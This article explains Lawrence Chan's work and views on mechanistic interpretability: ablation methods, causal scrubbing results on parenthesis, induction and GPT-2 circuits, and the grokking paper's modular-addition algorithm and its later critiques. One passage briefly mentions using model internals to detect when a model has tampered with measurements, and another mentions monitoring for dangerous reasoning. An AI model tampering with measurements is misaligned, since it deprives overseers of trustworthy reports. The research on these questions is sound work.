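# Lawrence Chan's views on the promise and limits of mechanistic interpretability

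## Lawrence Chan and the problem of checking explanations of neural networks

Lawrence Chan is an alignment researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. He is best known for two joint works in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations its parts perform. The causal scrubbing posts of 2022 propose a test for such explanations, and the grokking paper of 2023 explains in unusual detail how one very small network does addition. Chan has since written a good deal about how much such research can deliver, and has changed some of his views.

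Alignment researchers want to see inside neural networks because developers design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers almost never understand these mechanisms. Understanding them reliably could let people monitor a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, or predict what it will do in untested situations.

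### Chan's career and his part in joint work

Chan earned degrees in computer science and business at the University of Pennsylvania, where he worked with the psychologist Philip Tetlock on using machine learning for forecasting. He then became a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientists Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell. He also worked on interpretability and adversarial training (training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail) at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, according to *Lawrence Chan*, a biography he wrote for the site of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. By January 2023 he was at ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center that assessed whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The team later became METR, an independent nonprofit.

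His work there concerned safety standards for AI companies. In September 2023 he published *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals*, a list of nine projects he would consider if he had the time, including mechanistic interpretability. He left about a month and a half later to do interpretability research and get other people's papers finished. He also organised a workshop on interpretability at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. He returned to METR in August 2024 and has since called leaving a mistake in hindsight.

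By November 2026, Chan's profile on the forum LessWrong, under the name LawrenceC, listed METR as a former employer and the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) as the current one. The profile gives no job title. Cal OES's duties include receiving reports of critical safety incidents under the state's frontier AI law, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

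In the 2023 post, Chan wrote that much of the value he had added over the previous year and a half came from helping projects "get out the door" as proper papers. He gave the grokking paper and the causal scrubbing posts as examples.

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) includes a statement of who did what. Neel Nanda was the main research contributor. He worked out the network's algorithm from its weights and found the principal evidence for it. Tom Lieberum built the minimal version of the experiment and first noticed the regular patterns inside the network. According to the statement, Chan did the framing and the technical writing, but he also contributed research. He devised one of the measures used to follow the network through training, and he tested how far the results held for other small networks with different designs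 and random starting points. So "writing it up" slightly undersells his contribution, though Nanda made the central discovery.

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* has eight authors, including Chan and Garriga-Alonso. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the version on LessWrong, carries a note that the names are in alphabetical order. Later papers cite the work as "Chan et al.", which makes it look more like one person's idea than it was. Because Chan wrote both versions with others, their claims are weaker evidence of his personal opinion than the posts and comments he wrote alone, which sometimes differ in emphasis from the joint work.

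### Weights, activations and loss

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The network takes an input that has been turned into lists of numbers, then multiplies and adds through a series of layers. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with every input. Anyone with access to the model can read all the weights and activations, but it is difficult to say what they are for.

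Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and blocks of neurons. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, so the network's computation at the last word can depend on a name ten words earlier. The blocks of neurons then process the information at each position separately.

The loss measures a network's error and falls as its answers improve. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss on the training examples (the training loss). Researchers also measure the loss on examples held back from training to see whether the network has learned anything general. When a network chooses among several answers, the loss on one example is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. The network in the grokking paper chooses among 113 answers. Blind guessing would assign each a probability of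 1/113, which gives a loss of about 4.73. The trained network had a loss of about 0.00000024 on unseen examples, which means it assigned the correct answer a probability of almost exactly one.

That network is a toy model, a very small network trained on a simple task so that researchers can study it in full. It has one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run the network on every one of them, which nobody can do with a commercial language model.

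### Circuits and three kinds of ablation

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that a researcher claims carries out a specific task. A much-studied example comes from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 tends to continue with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues picked out a set of attention heads and argued that these find the name.

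Researchers test a claim of this kind by ablation, which means removing or replacing the output of one part of the network and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the part matters for the task, performance should drop. If they ablate everything outside a circuit and performance holds up, the circuit seems to be enough for the task. The result depends heavily on what they substitute for the missing output, as a small invented example shows.

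Suppose a network receives four inputs whose correct answers are 19, 21, 29 and 31. One part of it outputs 9, 11, 9 and 11, and the rest outputs 10, 10, 20 and 20. The network adds the two numbers and is right every time. The loss in this example is the squared error, averaged over the four inputs.

| What replaces the part's output | Network's answers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact network) | 19, 21, 29, 31 | 0 |
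| Zero (zero ablation) | 10, 10, 20, 20 | 101 |
| Its average, 10 (mean ablation) | 20, 20, 30, 30 | 1 |
| Its output on a random different input (resampling ablation) | Exact a third of the time, otherwise off by 2 | About 2.7 |

All three interventions remove the same information, whether the part should supply a 9 or an 11, yet the losses range from 1 to 101. Most of the loss from zero ablation comes from also removing the value of roughly 10 that the rest of the network relies on receiving from this part. If the part put out exactly 10 on every input, and the correct answers were 20, 20, 30 and 30, it would carry no information about the input. Mean and resampling ablation would then produce no loss, but zero ablation would still produce a loss of 100.

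Mean ablation avoids this problem, but 10 is a value that the part never outputs. This is harmless in a network that only adds, but in a real network later parts may react unpredictably to a value that did not occur in training. Resampling ablation always supplies a value that the part does produce, and cuts only the link between that value and the current input. Redwood Research preferred it for this reason. The causal scrubbing post argues that researchers usually want to test the claim that a part carries no information relevant to the task, and resampling tests this most directly.

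In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, a paper on which Chan gave feedback, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue that no one kind of ablation is right for every purpose, because the choice partly determines what task the circuit is supposed to perform. They studied tiny transformers compiled from known code, so they knew the true algorithm. One connection in such a model carried only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. This connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Earlier researchers had used zero ablation to define the correct circuit and resampling to search for it, and had concluded that three automatic search methods fell short. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both steps and had every method search connection by connection, all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

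### How a plausible explanation can be wrong

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and check the hypothesis. But a false hypothesis can pass some of the checks.

Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and gets 90 per cent of such sentences right. A researcher notices an attention head that is very active at the end of these sentences and proposes that it retrieves the capital. The researcher zero-ablates the head, and accuracy falls to 5 per cent. This could happen because the head retrieves the capital. It could also happen if the head only signals that the name of a city should come next and other parts of the model supply the particular city, because without the signal the model would continue with "a" or "known for". The experiment shows that the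 model needs the head for this task, but it doesn't favour either explanation of what the head does.

A different experiment would distinguish the two explanations. The researcher could take the head's output on "The capital of Japan is" and insert it while the model processes the sentence about France. The answer should shift towards "Tokyo" if the head retrieves capitals, but remain "Paris" if it only signals that a city should come next. Output from an unrelated sentence would not distinguish them, because it would also remove that signal, and the model should again fail under both explanations.

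A study of a microprocessor, a machine that engineers understand completely, provides a real example of the same mistake. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip from an early games console and disabled its transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study damage to parts of a brain, to see whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others had no effect. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and some were necessary for only one game because that game happened to depend on an operation the others did not need. A naive reader of the data might wrongly conclude that one of these was a "Donkey Kong transistor", specific to that game.

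Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, because in some networks other parts compensate when researchers remove one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites this "hydra effect" as one reason why a correct account of a mechanism may still not give researchers control over the behaviour. It also notes that researchers often cannot tell whether the computation they have found is enough to produce the result or is one of several that produce it together.

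Researchers want a faithful explanation, one that matches the real causes of the network's behaviour. In practice they score circuits for faithfulness, but the scores are less reliable than they look. For the GPT-2 circuit, the score compares how strongly the model favours the right name over the wrong one, with and without the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the full model's preference. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with small changes of method. Using resampling instead of mean ablation lowered the score. Ablating the connections outside the circuit, rather than whole parts, raised it substantially, and in the version closest to the original hypothesis the median was well over 100 per cent. Scores also varied enormously between sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual examples.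 These results don't prove that the circuit is wrong, but they show that the 87 per cent figure depends partly on how the experiment was done. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared had each used a different method.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) also describes how replacing the examples that define a behaviour with others that have the same meaning can yield a substantially different circuit. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible circuits can remain even after researchers select for both faithfulness and small size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether such circuits might be equivalent descriptions of the same mechanism, and found that its own were not interchangeable in function.

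How much this matters depends on what an explanation is for. Someone who only wants a tool that works on a concrete task can judge an explanation by its usefulness, even if rival explanations remain. Finding out which algorithm the network really runs requires evidence that rules those rivals out. So does certifying that a model is safe by examining its internals, because two explanations that make the same predictions on every tested input may make different predictions on the next one.

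## Causal scrubbing, 2022: a test for explanations and what it showed

In December 2022 Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, a procedure that turns an explanation of a network into a demanding prediction and checks it automatically. If an explanation implies that some part of the network treats two inputs alike, then replacing that part's activations on one input with its activations on the other should not harm performance. Causal scrubbing makes such replacements throughout the network at once and measures how much performance remains. Redwood Research pointed out that researchers had previously relied mostly on checks designed for each case, so anyone assessing a result had to understand both the explanation and the network in depth.

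### How the test works

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of two graphs and a map between them. One graph represents the network, with computations as nodes and arrows showing which results feed into which. The other is a smaller graph that a person can read, and the map matches each of its nodes to a node in the network's graph. Researchers may redraw the network's graph in any way that leaves its outputs the same, for instance by splitting a sum into terms to make a claim about only one of them. Leaving part of the network out of the map amounts to claiming that it is irrelevant to the behaviour.

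Redwood's example is a network that takes three numbers. Parts A, B and C feed into part D, which gives the answer. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D checks whether at least one of them is, and C and the third number are irrelevant.

The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on (8, 0, 4) can replace its activation on (5, 6, 7). B's activation cannot, because the second number is above 3 only in (5, 6, 7). D's can, because at least one of the first two numbers is above 3 in each input.

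The algorithm applies this reasoning backwards from the output. It starts with a randomly chosen reference input, say (5, 6, 7), whose correct answer is "true". To get an activation for D, it picks a random input on which D should have the same value, such as (8, 0, 4). It then finds a separate replacement for each of A, B and C and computes D's activation from those, rather than copying D's activation on (8, 0, 4). The table continues the example with invented choices for A, B and C.

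| Part | What the replacement input must have | Input chosen |
|---|---|---|
| D | At least one of the first two numbers above 3, like (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | First number above 3, like (8, 0, 4) | (4, 1, 9) |
| B | Second number not above 3, like (8, 0, 4) | (9, 2, 2) |
| C | No requirement | (1, 7, 5) |

The process continues down to the input numbers. A receives the 4 from (4, 1, 9), but its second and third numbers come from an unrelated input, because the hypothesis treats them as irrelevant to A. Finally, the algorithm compares the network's answer with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7), even though the network may never have processed that input. It repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss.

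If the hypothesis is false, the network should fail on some of these runs. Suppose A really checks whether the first number is above 6. The intact network still gets (5, 6, 7) right because of B. The scrubbed network (the network with all the replacements made) gets it wrong, because the 4 supplied to A and the 2 supplied to B both fail the real checks.

Redwood reported results as the percentage of loss recovered:

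loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (random loss − intact loss) × 100%

The random loss comes from shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs. A score of 100 per cent means the replacements did not raise the average loss, and 0 per cent means the scrubbed network did no better than the shuffled one. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100 per cent, so they aren't strictly fractions of a whole.

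### The parenthesis checker

Redwood first applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The model has three layers with two attention heads each, and it classified 99.99 per cent of the test strings correctly. The researchers had already studied it by hand and believed it made two checks. The first is whether the string contains equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The second is whether, reading from right to left, there is ever an opening parenthesis that no later parenthesis closes.

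The first hypothesis covered only which three heads deliver the results of these checks to the output, and it recovered 88 per cent of the loss. When the researchers added that two of the heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, the score rose to 93 per cent. They noted that the first score alone would not have shown that anything was missing. Under causal scrubbing, a hypothesis that names the wrong property scores almost as well as one that names the property the network uses, if the two properties nearly always occur together.

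Scores fell as the researchers specified in more detail how the heads get their information. The final, most detailed hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 1.22, compared with 0.0003 for the intact network and 4.30 for the shuffled one. Its score was therefore 72 per cent, meaning that it recovered 72 per cent of the difference between the shuffled and intact losses. Accuracy fell to 82 per cent. Redwood concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways.

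The result looks worse when compared with that of a much simpler program. Only 26 per cent of the test strings were balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26 per cent probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, less than half that of the scrubbed network. By Redwood's formula, it would recover 87 per cent of the loss. The formula gives it such a high score because the random baseline is so bad. The shuffled network makes very confident predictions, and confident mistakes greatly increase the loss.

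One of the researchers acknowledged in a comment that the original post should have included this comparison, but still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed network remains overconfident, and the researcher expected that simply rescaling its outputs would make it much better than the constant guess. The accuracy figures give this some support, since the scrubbed network was right 82 per cent of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 per cent of the time. But the researcher reported no result for the rescaling, and another commenter replied that numbers worse than those of a constant guess need extensive justification.

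### Induction heads

The second experiment concerned induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). If token A is followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head at the second A attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. Redwood's example in *Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* is a text that mentions "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs", where the model should predict "ley".

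The standard account, similar to one that Anthropic had published, involves two heads. A previous-token head in the first layer records at each position the token just before it, so the position of "ley" stores "urs". An induction head in the second layer, working at the second "urs", searches for a position with a matching record and copies the token there. This account includes three claims: what the induction head searches for depends only on the current token, what it matches against comes only from the previous-token head, and what it copies depends only on the token at the matching position.

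Redwood tested the account on a model with two layers of attention heads and no blocks of neurons, using web text that ended in a kind of token where induction often helps. The three claims recovered 51, 79 and 90 per cent of the loss when tested separately, but only 35 per cent when tested together. The researchers then revised the account several times.

| Account of the induction heads | Loss recovered |
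|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Search and matching also use the last three tokens | 76% |
| As above, but with four first-layer heads left intact for search and matching | 91% |
| Four heads no longer left intact; for search, three of them treated as attending only to the current token | 86% |

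Redwood preferred the last version despite its lower score, because it makes more specific claims and so allows more replacements. (The post's introduction gives 89 per cent for the refined account, but the experiment gives 86.) The researchers had also asked some of Anthropic's authors to predict the result of the first test, and their guesses were roughly right. So the specialists already knew that the standard account was a simplification, and the experiment measured how much it left out.

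These scores aren't comparable with those for the parenthesis checker. A score of zero corresponds to a loss of 0.213, which is the loss when only the two induction heads receive a different text. The intact model's loss was 0.160. Recovering 35 per cent therefore means closing about a third of the 0.053 gap caused by disrupting those two heads while the rest of the model works normally.

*Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) examined induction heads again, using a related method. The method tests claims about which paths through a network matter, and when a claim fails, it shows where the discrepancy comes from.

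### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2

Unlike these two models, GPT-2 was a language model that people used. Its circuit for finding the right name in sentences about John and Mary became the best-known test case. Researchers call the task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of the sentence. Alexandre Variengien, who had worked on the original study of the circuit, applied causal scrubbing to it at Redwood.

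Variengien measured how strongly the model favoured the right name over the wrong one, rather than the loss. When he preserved the attention heads and connections in the circuit, along with all the blocks of neurons, the scrubbed model kept 50 per cent of the original preference on average. When he also restricted the paths through the blocks of neurons, it kept 22 per cent. The original paper had reported 87 per cent. Results varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first test.

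Variengien gave two reasons for the gap between 50 and 87. Resampling did more damage than the paper's mean ablation. The paper had also preserved whole heads, so a head could receive correct information through connections missing from the circuit diagram. Causal scrubbing cut those connections. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit was one of the best small sets of paths to look at, but that many other paths mattered and had no short description.

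Chan drew on this result in a review of the paper and its accompanying post. In the beginning of the review, which appears in *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, he praises the work for "Actually poking inside a real model". Most comparable research at the time studied toy models, and this was one of the first attempts to explain a nontrivial behaviour in a real language model, though a small one. Chan also credited the work with inspiring causal scrubbing, and he saw value in a mistake in an early version, where mean ablation had left in information useful for the task and made important parts of the circuit look unimportant. He had helped the authors respond to their peer reviewers, so he was not a detached reviewer.

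Chan still had serious reservations. He thought the circuit was probably incomplete, citing Variengien's test, and probably fitted too closely to one measure, the average preference between the names. He also objected that early presentations suggested the model would confidently predict "Mary", when the study showed only that it preferred "Mary" to "John". He was torn about the task, which suits interpretability because a neat algorithm can solve it, but he suspected that the prominence of such tasks had drawn attention away from the memorised facts and loose statistical patterns that language models also rely on.

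### Wrong explanations with good scores

Some commenters worried that causal scrubbing was too strict a test for circuits. Redwood replied that a true hypothesis permits all the replacements, so a drop in performance means that some part of the hypothesis is wrong. The opposite worry, that a hypothesis can score well without being right, is harder to dismiss.

Redwood acknowledged this from the start. For example, some heads in GPT-2 make the right answer on the name task less likely. A hypothesis that ignores them can make the remaining heads look more effective than they are, and so hide that it is missing other important parts.

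Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, looked for further failures of the method by testing it on small artificial programs whose workings they knew. It did well on a program that adds four digits in a particular order. They tried all 24 orderings as hypotheses, and the loss was higher for orderings that were more wrong. But they also constructed cases in which a false hypothesis recovered 100 per cent of the loss.

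One of these programs adds up a list of numbers and mistakenly adds 2 to the total. The last number is always 1 or −1. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores it, so causal scrubbing replaces it with 1 or −1 at random. Half the time the number stays the same, and the error remains 2. A quarter of the time a 1 becomes −1, and the error falls to 0. In the remaining quarter a −1 becomes 1, and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, the same as the intact program's.

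Scheurer and colleagues point out that anyone looking at the individual inputs would notice the problem, and that such cancellation is more likely when a model performs poorly. Their other example, in which the model did no better than random, is weaker evidence against the score, because the loss-recovered formula then divides by zero. They also warn that a hypothesis can be correct but vague. If it treats a whole section of a network as a single step that sorts a list, a perfect score doesn't show which sorting method the network uses.

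One of the method's authors replied that false hypotheses can make true predictions, and regretted describing causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses rather than a way to derive a strong prediction from them. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the causal scrubbing posts, suggested choosing the permitted replacements that make a hypothesis look worst. One of the critics thought that looking only at the worst result would deal with their main examples, but might show less clearly how wrong a hypothesis is.

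Other commenters proposed comparing the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the intact network's, instead of comparing their average losses. Redwood resisted this because researchers would then have to explain even random noise that didn't affect average performance. A commenter objected that apparent noise on one set of inputs may be a mechanism that matters on another. This objection is serious if the goal is to predict a model's behavior in new situations. In his review of the GPT-2 work, Chan accepted Redwood's reasoning for explanations of good performance, but added that someone trying to understand a model's failures needs to explain more than its successes.

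### The relation to causal abstraction

Others had tested explanations by exchanging activations between inputs before Redwood did. A Stanford group led by Atticus Geiger had been developing a closely related approach, causal abstraction, since 2020, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking Human-Intelligible Explanations* describes. Like causal scrubbing, causal abstraction compares a network with a simpler, readable model by mapping one onto the other. One of the causal scrubbing authors said the team knew this work well and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it in the main post.

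The three-number example shows the difference. For the input (5, 0, 7), the first number alone makes the answer true. A researcher using causal abstraction might replace A's activation with the one from (1, 0, 7) and check that the answer changes to false, as the simple model predicts. Causal scrubbing would never make that replacement, because it only makes replacements that should leave performance intact. But it makes many at once and can give different parts of the network different inputs.

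A commenter who had first called the two methods fundamentally the same idea later gave these differences more weight, but was unsure how often they would lead to different verdicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes causal scrubbing, path patching and other methods in terms of its own theory. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) proposed a shared benchmark for interpretability methods, with four tasks and five models, because the field still lacked settled standards of evaluation.

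### What the co-authors concluded

A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. If they had been around 95 per cent, he would have been inclined to call the explanations basically correct. Given the actual scores, he couldn't tell whether the explanations were good enough for alignment or so incomplete as to be nearly useless.

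In his review of the GPT-2 work, Chan shows how even a high score can mislead. Suppose random guessing gives a loss of 10, the full model's loss is 2.1, and the scrubbed model's is 2.6. The explanation then recovers about 94 per cent of the loss. But a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might also achieve a loss of 2.6. If so, the missing 6 per cent could include everything the large model can do that the small one can't, and those abilities may be the most important to explain for safety. Chan made this criticism of circuit research on real models in general, including work that uses causal scrubbing.

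By the time Shlegeris reviewed the causal scrubbing post, he still thought its measure was by far the most reasonable one available, but he saw the work's negative results as its main contribution. He was glad that these had helped persuade Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later. He had come to think that researchers would not be able to produce very faithful explanations of any model beyond toy ones, and he wished Redwood had never tried. He thought researchers should judge methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements.

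He said few people had taken up causal scrubbing because it was annoying to implement, it made explanations look bad (accurately, in his view), and researchers in the field did not care enough about checking whether their explanations were faithful. The method can also be slow, because the number of paths to process can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

Chan agreed that the work was a solid contribution, that the measure was "reasonable-ish", and that its use was limited partly because scores were persistently bad. But he thought Shlegeris had overlooked some successes. Chan had written his own version of the test to check the explanation of the modular-addition network and similar work on other mathematical operations, and the modular-addition results "held up quite well". Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability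 challenges, and Erik Jenner was still working on a closely related research programme. Shlegeris thanked him and accepted that the method had found some uses.

They disagreed less than it might seem from this exchange. Chan's successes were on toy or very small models, which Shlegeris had excluded from his claim, and Chan did not argue in his reply that faithful explanations of larger models were feasible. The experiments don't settle that question. A low score shows that a particular explanation is inadequate, but a better one may exist, as when the score on induction heads rose from 35 to 86 per cent. That improvement required a longer and messier explanation of two heads in a tiny model, which is some reason to share Shlegeris's pessimism. One opening statement in *How Useful Is Mechanistic Interpretability?*, a dialogue between Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Neel Nanda, is more cautious: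 existing work explains too little of models' performance to be close to achieving the field's ambitious aims, but it is hard to be very confident that a new field will fail.

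## Grokking, 2022 to 2024: a detailed explanation and what it left out

The modular-addition explanation that Chan checked with causal scrubbing comes from the grokking paper. Grokking is when a network suddenly starts answering unseen cases correctly, long after it has memorised its training data. Nanda and colleagues worked out which algorithm their network ends up using, then tracked how it developed during training. Later work has largely supported their description of the algorithm, but their account of why grokking happens has held up less well.

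### The task and the training curve

The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through those pairs) and tested it on the rest. By about epoch 1,400 the network had memorised the training pairs but still did badly on the test pairs. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs.

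Grokking depended on the amount of training data. Networks that trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs generalised straight away, and those that trained on 10 or 20 per cent had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Grokking also depended on regularisation, which pushes training towards simpler solutions. The main experiment used weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Without regularisation, the networks memorised the training pairs and never grokked.

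### Addition on a circle

A clock adds modulo 12 by rotation, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The network adds modulo 113 in much the same way. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle when k = 1, and 14 places apart when k = 14.

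The network then needs the cosine and sine of the combined angle. Writing w for 2πk/113, it gets them from two identities of school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct remainder gets the highest score.

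The same method works modulo 7, where 5 + 4 = 9 gives 2. The score for each answer is cos(2πk(9 − c)/7).

| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads the highest-scoring wrong answers by 0.38 with k = 1 alone and by 1.60 with both frequencies. Some of that increase comes from adding two scores, but the average lead per frequency also doubles, to 0.80, because the two circles give high scores to different wrong answers.

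Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is 113. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but it scores −0.990 at frequency 35. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### Evidence for the algorithm

Circles would explain the regular patterns that Lieberum had noticed, since activity throughout the network rises and falls in waves as the input numbers increase. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the layer that represents the inputs, and later layers used five of them. A weighted sum of the five predicted cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores.

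A network could contain such waves without relying on them, so the researchers altered the network to check. They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using one frequency, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. When they deleted everything from the output scores except the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the deleted material had been slightly harming performance. Removing just ten components from the neurons' output, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than blind guessing.

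Chan did the analysis for appendices that extend this to other networks. Four more networks of the same design, with different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, and the frequencies differed between networks. Every network that trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm.

### Three phases of training

Knowing the key frequencies let the researchers measure memorisation and the circle algorithm separately during training. The restricted loss is calculated with only those frequencies left in the output, so it shows how well the circle algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss is calculated on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it shows how much the network can still do from memory.

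| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell, and the network did not yet use the key frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The weights shrank sharply and test loss suddenly fell |

The algorithm formed gradually over thousands of epochs, while the ordinary loss curves showed no sign of it. Accuracy jumped later, as the network lost what it had memorised. Chan's measure of how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies rose sharply during this cleanup.

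Nanda and colleagues hoped that similar measures could reveal new abilities forming in larger models before those abilities appear in behaviour. But they could find the key frequencies only by examining the finished network, and they acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come.

### What Chan later found missing

In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues speculated about why the network changes its method. A network that memorises needs more machinery for every extra training example, while the circle algorithm, which generalises, needs the same amount however many examples there are. With enough data, the circle algorithm can reach the same training loss with smaller weights, and weight decay then favours it. They called the evidence for this only suggestive.

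In 2024 Chan wrote that the team's understanding of grokking in late 2022 was "importantly incomplete". For example, the team had mostly just observed that general solutions have smaller weights, rather than explaining why. It had also suggested that weight decay favours solutions that spread the computation widely, a claim Chan now called "somewhat false". He pointed to later theoretical work on efficiency, meaning how low a training loss a circuit achieves for its size.

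In 2023, Varma and colleagues used the same idea to explain grokking as a competition under weight decay between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their explanation predicted two new effects, which experiments then confirmed. One is ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on too little data. The other is semi-grokking, a delayed improvement that stops short of full accuracy. Confirming these predictions is better evidence for the explanation than fitting it to an already known training curve.

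Another gap concerned the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights. In their Omnigrok experiments, Liu and colleagues had induced or eliminated grokking by controlling the size of the starting weights, which suggested that size itself mattered. But they used the optimiser Adam, which takes steps of roughly the same size however large the weights are. A step of 0.001 changes a weight of 1 by 0.1 per cent, but a weight of 10 by only 0.01 per cent. Chan pointed out that networks with larger weights therefore effectively learn more slowly at the same nominal learning rate. Some of the delay that researchers attributed to large weights may be slow learning. He thought the same neglect of training dynamics probably explained why his own team had struggled to get results with a different optimiser.

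The last gap was in the description of the algorithm itself. The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply cosines and sines, but its neurons only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU. Two of the four attention heads did the multiplication for one frequency each. The neurons had to supply the products for the other three frequencies, and the paper showed that these products were present but did not explain how the neurons made them. Chan mentioned one possibility, which is that a combination of ReLUs can approximate the square of a number, and squares are enough for multiplication because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

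Chan said it was unclear how much any of these gaps mattered. The first two concern how training reaches the algorithm, so they don't weaken the ablation evidence about the finished network. But because of the gap about multiplication, one layer remained largely a black box even in this unusually complete explanation.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The original paper also made the circle algorithm look more inevitable than it is. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the algorithm Nanda had found, which they named the Clock, but a version whose attention was the same for every input used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

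The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same total have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network can read the total from the line. The method is weak for opposite points because they average to the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same average as 2 and 8, although their totals differ. The score for an answer c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that approaches zero for opposite points.

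When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, this formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. One circle gave the right answer for only 33 per cent of pairs, but three circles together did so for 91 per cent, because each is weak on different pairs.

These results support the original explanation for standard one-layer transformers and show that a small design change can make it wrong. Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers in the experiments arranged their numbers in clean circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Chan had found the circle algorithm in every two-layer network he listed, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because Zhong and colleagues deliberately varied the attention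 and applied a strict test for circles.

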